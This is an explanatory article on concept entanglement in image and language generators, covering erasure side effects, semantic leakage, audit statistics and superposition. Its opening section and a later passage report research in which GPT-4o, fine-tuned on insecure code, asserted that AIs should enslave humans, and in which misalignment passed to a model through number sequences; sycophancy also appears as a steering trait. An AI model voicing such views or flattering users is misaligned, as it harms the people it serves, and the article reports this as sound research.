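# Concept Entanglement in Generative Models: Why Learning or Changing One Concept Affects Another

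## What does it mean for two concepts to be entangled?

Two concepts in a generative model are entangled when evoking, training or changing one of them affects the other. A concept here is anything a model can depict or express as a unit, such as an object, an artistic style, a topic or a character trait. For example, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues found in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) that nearly every picture an image generator made for the prompt "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used an especially thorough method to erase horses from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the method also erased donkeys. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write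 code with security holes, and the model began to answer ordinary questions by asserting that AIs should enslave humans.

Researchers use "entangled" for all of these, and also for a geometric property of numbers inside the model that users don't see. Telling these uses apart requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### Two kinds of generative model

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder later turns back into pixels. Its training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, e)‖², where ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy compressed picture at noise level t, e the encoded caption, and ε_θ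 the network's prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise it predicts. Wang and colleagues used 50 such steps per image.

A separate network called a text encoder turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoising network uses these through cross-attention. For each region of the image, it computes how much weight to give each piece of the prompt and mixes in information from the pieces in that proportion. (Some newer generators, such as FLUX, process text and image together in joint attention layers instead of using a separate cross-attention step.) No part of this process is reserved for "horse". The words "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" can produce much of the same internal state even when the prompt doesn't mention a horse.

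A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Chat models work the same way, after further training on conversations.

### Activations, directions and fine-tuning

Both kinds of network consist of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. The small language models trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) have 16 layers, each of which produces an activation of 1,024 numbers for every token. Activations change with the input, but the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its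 input, stay fixed after training.

An activation of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and much research assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) presents this "linear representation hypothesis" in its usual form, as the claim that adding a concept's direction to the activation should bring the concept into the output. To find a concept's direction, researchers typically collect activations from inputs with and without the concept, then either take the difference between the two groups' averages or train a simple classifier to separate the groups.

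Cosine similarity measures how far two directions point the same way. For directions a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Take (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, and a step of one unit along (1, 0) also carries the activation 0.6 units along the other direction. In large spaces even modest values mean something, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically differ from perpendicular by a cosine of only about 0.03.

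Researchers can change a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs, which is called steering, or by changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on new data. Because updating billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, many experiments use a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapter instead. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Although the adapter is small, the matrix it modifies helps process every input, whatever the topic of the training data.

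### Association, overlap and coupling

*Association in outputs* is the probability that concept B appears when the prompt asks for A, written P(concept B | prompt for A). It can be measured without access to the model's internals. Abdel Magid and colleagues generate many images per prompt, run an object detector over them, and calculate the share of images that contain each concept. A concept that appears under every prompt has no particular tie to any of them, so they compare prompts that differ in one word. For example, "jogging" produced a woman in roughly 60 percent of images, while "running" produced a man in about 80 percent. This method can count only concepts that the detector recognises.

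*Overlap in activations* can be measured by the distance between two concepts' activations. Wang and colleagues filled 50 prompt templates with different concept words and recorded the activations at a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through denoising. They averaged the activations for each concept and computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the averages. The distance was 0.158 between horse and pony, 0.329 between horse and donkey, and more than 0.65 between castle and every animal.

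Averages can hide how much the activations of two concepts overlap, so the same group also estimated the share of a concept's activations that lie close to those of its neighbours, where "close" means no farther than the typical distance between two activations of the concept itself. The share was 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle, although both had a similar number of neighbouring concepts. These values apply only to the model and the point in it where they were measured, and at an earlier denoising step the share for castle was 0.77. In language models, *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the directions for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

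*Coupling under intervention* means that changing concept A changes concept B. The intervention may be erasure, steering or fine-tuning, and a claim of coupling is incomplete unless it specifies which. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls the absence of coupling causal separability, meaning that intervening on one concept leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Unlike cosine similarity, coupling can be asymmetric. Ong, Sim and colleagues found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) that steering the language model Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

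These three measure different quantities, as a toy model shows. Suppose a layer's activation is just two numbers, (x, y), and the direction for "necktie" is (1, 0). Later layers compute a beard score from x and y, and the image shows a beard if the score is at least 0.8. The table gives three versions of this model.

| What is present | Activation for a necktie prompt | Beard direction | Beard score | After one more unit of necktie |
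|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association only | (1, 1) | (0, 1), cosine 0 | y = 1, beard | Score stays at 1 |
| Overlap only | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8), cosine 0.6 | 1.25y = 0, no beard | Score stays at 0 |
| Coupling only | (1, 0) | (0, 1), cosine 0 | y + 0.5x = 0.5, no beard | Score rises to 1, beard appears |

With association only, the necktie prompt raises both the necktie and beard numbers, perhaps because most of the men with neckties in the training pictures had beards, but removing the necktie does not change the beard. With overlap only, the later layers do not use the part that the two directions share. With coupling only, the directions are perpendicular and ordinary prompts show no link, but the later layers mix the two numbers, so a strong enough push on one concept makes the other appear.

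Real models come close to some of these cases. The necktie and the beard come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which both occur mostly on men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that directions trained separately for such concepts point in similar ways. Moving an image along the original necktie direction added a necktie and also a moustache or eyeglasses. They then retrained the directions together, with a penalty on any pair that was not perpendicular, and the new necktie direction added a necktie and little else. The evidence is a set of example images from one generator, so it shows that separation is possible but not how often it works. It also suggests that part of the overlap came from how the original direction was estimated. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the same problem, in which an estimate for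 one concept can absorb the contribution of others that occur alongside it.

Perpendicular directions do not guarantee that two concepts can be changed independently. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making steering directions perpendicular did not eliminate interference between traits. Its example is warmth and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Even after the correction, hardly any of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Steering an internal feature that mostly tracked one of these concepts still often shifted several of the others.

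According to the theory, separable concepts are perpendicular under a suitable "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles adapted to the model. This measure may differ from the ordinary cosine formula above, so an ordinary cosine of zero does not guarantee that two concepts are separable. The number of concepts that can all be perpendicular to one another is also limited. Three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions, and a model with more features than dimensions must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition.

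Overlap is still relevant to coupling. Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models on the same Wikipedia text, varying how far the training procedure separated biology from everything else, and then made each model unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the best-separated models under two unlearning methods, but only 1.3 times as much under a third. The training procedure may have changed more than the overlap, but the data and unlearning methods were identical, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation across concepts in one model. Similarity is much less reliable for predicting coupling between particular pairs of concepts. Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours in three language models and found that the similarity of the steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation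 in steering side effects. Coupling is therefore worth checking for even when cosine similarity is low, although high similarity gives more reason to check.

### Which links are surprising, and which are unwanted

Horse and donkey look alike and appear in similar scenes, so anyone could guess in advance that they are related. For objects in image generators, such human judgements agree fairly well with the measured geometry. Wang and colleagues included deliberately unrelated controls, such as jellyfish, melon and police car, and none of these counted as a neighbour of any of the five concepts they studied.

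Insecure code and contempt for humanity share no vocabulary or setting. Neither do number sequences and misalignment, yet *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Such pairs are best called *seemingly* unrelated, because the link is observable under intervention but its mechanism is disputed and may involve something the two concepts have in common. For some odd pairs, the cause is known. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) discusses a generator that gives the president a red tie whenever the prompt has him writing a speech for the nation, because researchers planted the association.

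Whether a link between two concepts is unwanted is a separate question from whether it is surprising. The prompt "a village in winter" does not mention snow, but most users would be disappointed without it. A short prompt leaves nearly everything in the picture unspecified, and the model fills it in using learned associations. P(snow | winter) and P(wheelchair | disability) may both be close to 1, even though the first link is a sensible default and the second is a stereotype. Telling them apart requires knowing what the user meant and whether the model's association matches the world, where many disabled people do not use wheelchairs.

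It also matters how easily the user can overrule the default. Abdel Magid and colleagues illustrate one way to do this, the negative prompt. Many diffusion models make two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with empty text, and exaggerate the difference between them. Replacing the empty text with "wheelchair" pushes the image away from wheelchairs while the prompt still asks for a person with a disability.

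Scoring erasure requires the same judgement. Wang and colleagues count "puppy" and "labrador" among the neighbours of "dog", so a method that removes labradors along with dogs scores lower for damaging other concepts. But a labrador is a dog, and a user who wants dogs gone presumably wants labradors gone too. Checking whether erasing "horse" also removes donkeys is a fairer test, because a donkey is not a horse.

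## How often do ordinary prompts bring out things nobody asked for?

The rate varies too much between prompts for a single figure to be useful. A wheelchair appears in nearly every image for "a person with a disability", while one oil-painting prompt produces a nude about 13 percent of the time. Irrelevant words in a prompt also affect what language models write, though researchers measure this on a different scale. Most of the evidence concerns associations in outputs, starting with counts of what the images contain.

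### Auditing an image generator

Abdel Magid and colleagues call their counting method Concept2Concept. An auditor chooses a set of prompts, either written for the audit or taken from real users, and the generator makes a fixed number of images for each. An object detector then lists the concepts in every image and marks where each one is. Most of the experiments used Florence-2 as the detector, a vision-language model that captions an image and then locates the things in the caption.

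The frequency of a concept c is the share of all images that contain it:

P(c) = (number of images containing c) / (N × K).

A concept can be frequent because it turns up under every prompt, or because a few prompts bring it out nearly every time. The coefficient of variation tells these cases apart. It divides the standard deviation of the concept's frequency across prompts by its overall frequency:

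CV(c) = σ_c / P(c), with σ_c = √[ (1/N) Σ (P(c | t_i) − P(c))² ],

where P(c | t_i) is the share of images for prompt t_i that contain c.

In an invented audit, four prompts produce 250 images each, and only one prompt mentions disability. A wheelchair appears in 240 images for that prompt and in 20 for each of the others. That is 300 of the 1,000 images, so P(wheelchair) = 0.3. The frequencies per prompt are 0.96, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, which give a standard deviation of σ = 0.38 and a coefficient of variation of 1.27. If a person appears in 90 percent of the images for every prompt, the coefficient for that concept is 0. In the terms of Concept2Concept, the person is a persistent concept and the wheelchair is a triggered one.

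The auditor also counts co-occurrence, P(c, c′), the share of images that contain both c and c′. Two common concepts will often share an image by chance. Lift corrects for this, and its standard form is

lift(c, c′) = P(c, c′) / (P(c) × P(c′)).

Independent concepts have a lift of 1. Suppose that 100 images in the invented audit contain a ramp, and 96 of those also contain a wheelchair. If the two were independent, both would appear in 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of the images, or 30. The lift is 0.096 / 0.03 = 3.2, so the pair appears 3.2 times as often as expected by chance.

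A high lift between wheelchairs and ramps does not mean that drawing a wheelchair makes the generator draw a ramp. If all 100 ramps come from the disability prompt, where 96 percent of images have a wheelchair, chance predicts exactly the 96 images that contain both. The lift within that prompt is then 1, and the prompt brought out each object separately. Lift is also unreliable for rare concepts. If two objects each appear in only one of 1,000 images, and it is the same image, their lift is 1,000.

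In about 3,000 images generated from nine prompts, which combined three ages with three verbs, "jogging" produced mostly women and "running" mostly men. The clothes differed too. The detector found a woman together with leggings 205 times for "jogging", 23 times for "running" and 4 times for "sprinting". Few users who type "jogging" instead of "running" mean to change the runner's sex or outfit.

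The group used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 images for each of six prompts about disability. The general prompt produced the wheelchairs, while the specific ones added other details. "Cerebral palsy" mostly produced young boys, and "a chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. "A limb difference" produced people in shorts, sometimes with branch-like sticks that may be failed attempts at drawing crutches.

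The group also audited Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of prompts, generated images and users' choices between them, which developers use to train and score image generators. They drew ten samples of 1,000 entries and kept the image the user preferred from each entry. Some prompts that mentioned only a woman and her ethnicity or hair colour produced nude or sexualised images. They also found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. The creators of Pick-a-Pic had filtered the prompts with a list of keywords, but this can't catch content that the prompt never mentions. Because the samples contain only images that users preferred, and come from many generators, they don't show how often any one generator produces nudity for such prompts.

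All of these counts depend on the detector. When the group ran five detectors over the running images, the detected concepts differed, even between two detectors that used the same captions. Florence-2 found the most distinct concepts, though not necessarily correct ones. The counts also depend on the prompts. When the group repeated an earlier audit of professions, they counted women in about 20 percent of detections, compared with 32 percent in the original. They attribute the gap to the wording of the prompts, which often produced images with no detectable person.

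### Rare and indirect associations

A small audit will catch the wheelchairs but may miss rarer associations. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, mention that the prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13 percent of the time, presumably because so many oil paintings of models are nudes. They give this figure as an illustration, so it should be treated as approximate. At that rate, a batch of five images contains no nudes about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and an audit needs 22 images to bring the chance of seeing none below 5 percent.

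Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, measured this for prompts meant to test safety. They define a prompt's effectiveness as the share of random seeds (different starting noise) for which the generator produces the unwanted content. Most prompts in I2P, a widely used test set for harmful and sexual images, have low effectiveness. In their own larger collection, only 1,539 of 4,518 nudity prompts produced nudity for at least four seeds out of five. Ren and colleagues reasonably prefer highly effective prompts for testing erasure methods, since the others waste computing time on harmless images. The low rates matter more for ordinary use. The oil-painting prompt would count as ineffective, but getting a nude one time in eight would still be a problem for an art teacher.

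Associations can also bring back a concept that someone deliberately removed. Fuchi and Takagi gave the prompt "A painting of starry night." to a generator after an erasure method called SPM had removed Van Gogh's style. The model still produced a picture in that style, although the prompt doesn't name him. This single published image shows that indirect recovery can happen, but it is little evidence of how often. It is also an easy case, because *The Starry Night* is the title of one of Van Gogh's best-known paintings. In their other example, the association does what the user wanted. When asked for a musician playing "in front of a landmark of Paris", an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe.

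### When one word changes the meaning of another

In semantic leakage, a word in the prompt affects a part of the output that it should not. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) studies this with words that have two meanings. In the prompt "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the verb makes clear that the bats are animals, but the generator draws baseball bats. When asked for a zebra standing near a city bus station, it draws a zebra crossing.

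The group assembled 110 such prompts. It started with 30 examples from an earlier collection of known failures, used GPT-4o to write more, and kept only prompts for which the generated image contradicted the intended meaning. People confirmed that the intended meaning was unambiguous. FLUX-schnell, an openly available generator, drew the wrong thing for 94 percent of the prompts, and the related model FLUX-dev did so for 79 percent. Because the prompts were selected for causing failures, these are not failure rates for ordinary prompts.

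For Nano-Banana, a closed model from Google, the researchers paired each prompt with a second one that lacked the misleading cue, such as bats flying above a football stadium instead of a baseball stadium. In that example, they counted leakage only if the second prompt produced the animal and the first did not. Leakage occurred for 26 percent of the prompts, and for 42 percent of those in which the ambiguous word came after its cue. Nano-Banana probably leaks less than the FLUX models, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the paired test is stricter about what counts as leakage. A model that draws baseball bats over both stadiums would count as leaking in the test used for FLUX but not in the paired test.

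Kaplan and colleagues also tested 1,053 prompts from two standard benchmarks, which better reflect ordinary use. For pairs such as "pool" and "table" in "a pool by a table", they encoded the whole prompt, blanked out everything in the encoding except "pool", and generated an image from the rest. If a table appeared, but did not appear when they encoded "pool" alone, then "table" had influenced the encoding of "pool". In FLUX-schnell this happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.7 percent. Much of this influence is appropriate, since "old" should affect "man" in "an old man". Without pairs that belong together, the figure was 6.5 percent. That is still an upper estimate of visible errors, because an image generated from the full prompt can be correct even when one word's encoding has been influenced by another.

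The image alone doesn't show whether a baseball bat over the stadium came from the text encoder or from the network that removes the noise. Kaplan and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the encoding. For 93 percent of the 110 prompts, the part of the encoding that stood for the ambiguous word produced the wrong object by itself, while the same phrase encoded without the misleading context produced the right one. When they put this clean encoding back into the full prompt, FLUX-schnell's leakage fell from 94 to 14 percent. This suggests that most of the errors on these prompts come from the text encoder. It doesn't explain why the encoder ties "bats" to "baseball" so strongly, but the most likely reason is that the words often occur together in its training text.

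### Text inside the picture

Recent generators can write legible words on signs and posters and in subtitles. A user who asks for a sign with certain words on it normally wants the rest of the scene unchanged. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the meaning of the words affects the rest of the scene anyway.

The researchers chose 60 visual conditions, such as a dog in the scene, heavy fog or a watercolour style. In otherwise unrelated prompts, they asked the generator to display text expressing each condition. Six versions of each condition gave 360 images per model. Software then found the written words in each image and blurred or covered them, and a vision-language model scored from 0 to 1 whether the condition was visible in the rest of the picture.

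The average leakage score was 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 0.67 for Nano-Banana-2, 0.64 for FLUX-2-dev, 0.54 for Qwen-Image, and 0.38 for both LongCat and Z-Image-Turbo. Images with the same scene but different written text scored below 0.5, so the scene alone doesn't explain the results. Poor text rendering doesn't explain them either, because the two commercial systems spelled out more than 90 percent of the requested words and had the highest leakage scores.

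Li and colleagues also report that between 72 and 98 percent of the conditions leaked, depending on the model. They counted a condition as leaked if any one of its six versions succeeded. That measure makes sense for somebody worried about attackers, who can keep trying, but it overstates how often a user would see a leak from a single prompt.

Even the averages include some cases that are hard to call errors. Some of the texts were worded as instructions, such as "Have the person wear a yellow safety helmet in the image", and a model might reasonably follow them. In another example, a documentary shot has a subtitle about a drone above a mountain landscape, and drawing the drone seems fine because subtitles usually relate to what is on screen. A bus-station sign that mentions a brown leather suitcase is a better test, because nobody expects to see the suitcase there. Leakage was stronger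 when the scene suited the text, which suggests that part of the measured effect is reasonable inference from context, but it still occurred when the scene and text had little in common.

### Leakage in language models

Language models do something similar with text. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". When the prompt said that a man likes koalas, his favourite food in the completion was eucalyptus leaves.

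To measure this, they wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant concept and paired each with a control prompt that lacked it. For the koala prompt, the control is "His favorite food is". A separate program calculates how similar in meaning the concept is to each completion. The pair scores 1 if the concept is closer to the completion of the prompt that contains it, 0 if it is closer to the control completion, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs.

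A model with no leakage would have a Leak-Rate of 50 percent. A Leak-Rate of 75 percent could therefore mean that half of the completions leaked and the other half fell either way at random (0.5 + 0.25), not that three quarters leaked. All 13 models in the study scored above 50 percent, and GPT-4o scored between 70 and 85 percent, depending on how the program calculated similarity. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 67 percent with human judges and 71 to 77 percent with the programs, so the automatic scores are probably somewhat too high.

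Models leaked more after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The table gives the Leak-Rates from one of the similarity measures.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

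The difference is statistically significant for every model except Llama-2-13B. Gonen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning favours specific, informative answers over generic ones, and that a completion that picks up a detail from the prompt seems more specific. They did not test this explanation.

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, later ran the same 109 prompts on four small models from the Qwen2.5 family and found that leakage did not rise steadily with model size. On one similarity measure, the Leak-Rate rose from 69 percent for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 83 percent at 3 billion, then fell to 75 percent at 7 billion. The peak is partly an artefact, because the 3-billion model tended to repeat words from the prompt and the metric counts every such repetition as leakage. For example, a cake with tangerine orange icing got tangerine orange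 candles. The smallest model may have scored low because it often wrote the same continuation whatever the prompt had mentioned.

A concept can evidently influence a model's output just by being in the prompt. The school bus driver could be a bold guess about a person from the only fact available, so Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested prompts that give the fact about someone else, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's tastes are no evidence of Michael's, but all nine models still had Leak-Rates well above 50 percent, and four of them leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies words that a model is told to hide, and treats their influence on its unrelated creative writing as another case of semantic leakage.

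Chen and colleagues then tested gender stereotypes by telling the models that someone had walked past a place such as a cosmetics store and asking for the person's likely gender. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 percent when the person was walking down the street to 34.8 percent when the prompt mentioned a stereotypically female place or activity. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because neutral concepts also shifted a related measure slightly towards women. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, being near the place or activity had 73 percent of the effect of engaging with it, for instance by shopping in the store.

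Eight of the nine models in that study are small and open, and the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025. We therefore don't yet know how much the strongest chat models of late 2026 leak.

### When a default becomes a fault

Faults are easiest to identify when the image contradicts the prompt. If a prompt describes bats flying and the generator draws wooden bats instead of animals, it has made a mistake, whatever the user's taste. Defaults such as snow in a winter village don't contradict the prompt, so they need a different test.

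When a prompt leaves a detail open, its words may still be evidence for that detail. A person shopping at a cosmetics store is more likely to be a woman than a random passer-by is, so a model has some basis for guessing that the shopper is a woman. Walking past the store is hardly evidence. Since proximity alone produced nearly three quarters of the effect, most of what looks like inference in the shopping case may be association.

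A set of pictures can also misrepresent who works, even if each one, such as a picture of a male engineer, is plausible. In an audit of professions, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that women made up 28 percent of detections, compared with 47 percent of workers in US labour statistics. The group acknowledges that this comparison is debatable because US figures may not suit users elsewhere.

Whether leakage is a problem also depends on what the output is for. Asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, which is silly but harmless. Gonen and colleagues consider leakage neither good nor bad in itself, and Smilga argues that it can make writing more varied. After a sentence about a house painted charcoal black, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that a woman saw "a ghostly figure", while the smallest model wrote that she saw the same tree whatever the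 colour of the house. The ghostly figure makes a better story, but a detail added this way to a witness statement would be a serious error.

Some faults show up only when two prompts are compared. Kaplan and colleagues found that "a businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway. Each picture satisfies its prompt, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the person's gender had determined the kind of runway.

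## Why do models store different concepts in overlapping ways?

Models store different concepts in overlapping ways for two main reasons. First, many concepts keep appearing together in the training data, which can link related concepts such as iced coke and drinking glasses. Second, every layer has fewer dimensions than there are concepts worth representing, which can also link concepts that have nothing in common. This shortage of dimensions may explain some of the stranger effects of fine-tuning.

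### Concepts that keep appearing together

A common measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For concepts a and b,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ],

where p(a) is the share of training captions that mention a, and p(a, b) is the share that mention both. This is the logarithm of the lift used to audit image generators, applied to the training data instead of the output. Suppose that out of a million captions, 10,000 mention a broom, 5,000 a dustpan and 5,000 a violin. Chance predicts 50 captions with both a broom and a dustpan. If there are 2,000, the ratio is 40 and the PMI is 3.7, using natural logarithms. If only 5 captions mention both a broom and a violin, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is −2.3.

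Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used PMI to study CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of a CLIP model to encode prompts. They calculated the PMI of every pair among 21,718 common words in LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images. They then picked 200,000 pairs, each with an object for CLIP to recognise and an accessory. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and FLUX generated the image.

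CLIP recognised the same kinds of object less reliably when they appeared alongside things they are rarely seen with. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5 percent of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5 percent with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. This must be for accuracy averaged over many images, because CLIP is either right or wrong about a single image, and a 14-point gap is far too small to produce such a high correlation across individual images. PMI therefore predicts average accuracy very well but is little help in predicting whether CLIP will recognise the object in a particular image.

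FLUX might draw unusual pairs badly, which would make them harder to recognise. To check this, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of the accessory at a random position on real photographs of the main object. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. Larger versions of CLIP barely helped. The gap on the generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest. Further training on pasted pictures cut the gap on new pasted pictures to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated images.

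The same pattern appears in LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to process images. On two tests that ask questions about images, its accuracy was 15 points lower when the concepts in the question and answer rarely appeared together. These results are all correlational, since the researchers did not train CLIP on data with altered concept pairings.

### Unusual pairs in image generators

Image generators have a similar problem. Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL (a later version of Stable Diffusion) tended to draw a glass when asked for "a tea cup of iced coke". In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a third concept, the glass, which the prompt never mentions. Iced coke usually comes in a glass, so asking for it also brings in a glass, which replaces the tea cup.

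The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for more pairs of this kind and generated 20 images for each. They found 173 pairs for which SDXL got all 20 images wrong, including drinks in unusual containers, local dishes in foreign places and animals in unusual habitats. They selected these pairs because SDXL failed on them, so the number doesn't measure how often SDXL fails on unusual pairs in general. When they tried the tea cup example again in July 2024, newer versions of the generators still did poorly unless GPT-4 elaborated the prompt.

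*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem more generally. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with some concept C that conflicts with B. A butterfly can sit in a beehive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, so the prompt "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower.

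The group also looked at which parts of the picture each word influenced. In "a howling wolf", "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also the moon, which wasn't in the prompt. In "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" and "dart" both influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" influenced it more, and the model drew the woman with a pen.

FLUX scored 44.3 out of 100 for how well it followed 100 prompts chosen for their difficulty, compared with 93.5 for simple prompts. GPT-4o rated each image from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 20 to 100, so 44.3 corresponds to a little above 2 out of 5.

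Changing the prompt partway through generation gives more direct evidence that associations cause these failures. The prompt "A howling wolf and a flying bat at midday" produced a night scene with a moon. When Huberman and colleagues started with a dog and a bird in the prompt instead, then switched to the wolf and the bat once the layout had formed, the image showed a wolf and a bat in daylight. Zhao and colleagues used a similar method, prompting SDXL for the first steps with only the concept it tended to lose, such as the tea cup. More than half of the 173 pairs then produced at least one correct image.

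Neither group counted how often the concepts appear together in the training captions, so the last step of the explanation is an inference. The results for CLIP make it plausible, and anyone with access to the captions could check it by comparing the PMI of iced coke and glasses with that of iced coke and tea cups.

### More concepts than dimensions

Even if no two concepts ever appeared together, some would still have to overlap, because a layer has too few dimensions to give each concept its own. This kind of overlap is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how it works in networks small enough to understand completely.

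Their network receives a list of n feature values, x, compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix W is the direction d_i that stores feature i, and b is a list of constants that the network learns. Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction is

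x′_i = ReLU( ‖d_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨d_i, d_j⟩ x_j + b_i ),

where ⟨d_i, d_j⟩ is the dot product of two directions. The sum in the middle is interference from the other features, and it disappears if all the directions are perpendicular.

In the simplest example, a network stores two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. It recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, matching the inputs. If both features are 0.7, then h = 0 and both outputs are wrongly 0. But if each feature is present in 10 percent of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only 1 percent, so the network does better by storing both features in the number than by ignoring one.

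The same trade-off appeared when Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping features can interfere much less in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

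### Which concepts share space

Superposition leads to two easily confused predictions about which concepts overlap. The first concerns concepts that often appear together. In the toy networks, training made such features perpendicular if there was enough room, because any overlap would disturb them every time they appeared. When there wasn't enough room, they ended up side by side, where they reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. With still less room, two features a and b merged into the single direction (a + b)/√2, and the network could no longer tell them apart.

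The other prediction is that concepts that rarely or never appear together can share space with very little interference, because they are seldom present at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where features within a group always appeared together. The network made the features within each group nearly perpendicular, so the overlap was between the groups. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found something similar with two groups of 100 features that never appeared together. The connections between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative.

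*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls these two kinds of sharing structural and incidental interference. Its example of structural interference is the days of the week, which may share a small subspace because the model needs to represent their order. Its example of incidental interference is marine biology and abstract algebra. Hardly any text discusses both, so a model can use the same dimensions for both and tell from the context which one is meant. Changing one could then affect the other, even though the topics are unrelated.

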